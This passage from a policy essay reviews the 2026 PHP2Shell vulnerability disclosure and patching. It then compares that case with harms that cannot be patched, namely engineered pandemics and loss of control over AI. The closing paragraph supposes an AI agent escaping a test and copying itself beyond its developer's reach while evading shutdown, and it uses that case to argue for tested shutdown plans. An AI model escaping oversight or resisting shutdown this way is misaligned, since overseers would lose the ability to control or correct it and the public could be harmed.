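The maintainers then spent ten weeks preparing a fix and sharing it privately, so that large hosting companies could protect their servers before attackers learned the details. Information leaked just before the planned release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that the Foundation accused another firm, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early. The Foundation brought the announcement forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia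 Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October. By 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. But nobody had reported mass exploitation by then, and the confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, retracted its claim that the flaws were connected to an attack on a European government agency.

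The later evidence is more mixed. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged on 30 October that sharing fixes privately had worked, but added "We got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. Five days later Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers. The claim that there were no mass attacks is therefore well supported only for late October.

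Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because the first PHP2Shell repair was incomplete. Within days, another flaw had reopened the same line of attack, according to Arghire (2026) in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to answer because a prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm afterwards.

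On the whole, the case is evidence of resilience. AI helped defenders prove the flaw was dangerous and fix it before any known mass attack, and owners could protect a website by switching it off. But the defenders had ten weeks only because Calif and OpenAI reported what they found, whereas criminals would have kept it secret. Greig cites the security group Cisco Talos's estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive a fix.

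Much of the internet depended on a small, underfunded group of maintainers. AI had added to their work. Since July, they had dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unrepeatable reports. A government that wanted more resilience could start by funding people like them, without restricting anyone.

### Harms that nobody can patch

Maintainers can copy a software fix to every server at almost no cost, and an owner can disconnect a damaged server and restore it from a backup. Neither is possible in a pandemic. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, after about 1.5 million reported deaths. If infections doubled every three days without interruption, one case would become more than 10 million in the ten weeks PHP's maintainers spent on their repair.

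Resilience against an engineered pandemic therefore depends mostly on measures taken before the first infection. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts use AI to try to make dangerous compounds. If a government made screening compulsory, the rule would be precautionary and would burden suppliers who had harmed nobody, so it would have two of the three features they use to identify extraordinary measures. It would still be easy to justify, because the harm from a pandemic would be irreversible and screening costs little by comparison.

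Whether people can repair a loss of control depends on how far it has gone. If an agent breaks out of a test and its developer can still shut it down, people can handle it much like the PHP flaws, by closing the hole and restoring the damaged systems. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that better-defended computers would make such an escape less harmful. But a system that has copied itself to machines its developer can't reach might, unlike a software flaw, keep changing its methods as people try to stop it. PHP's maintainers could issue a second repair when the first proved incomplete, but a failed shutdown might give the system time to spread further. Developers should therefore have to test their shutdown plans before they need them, as California's November proposals would require.
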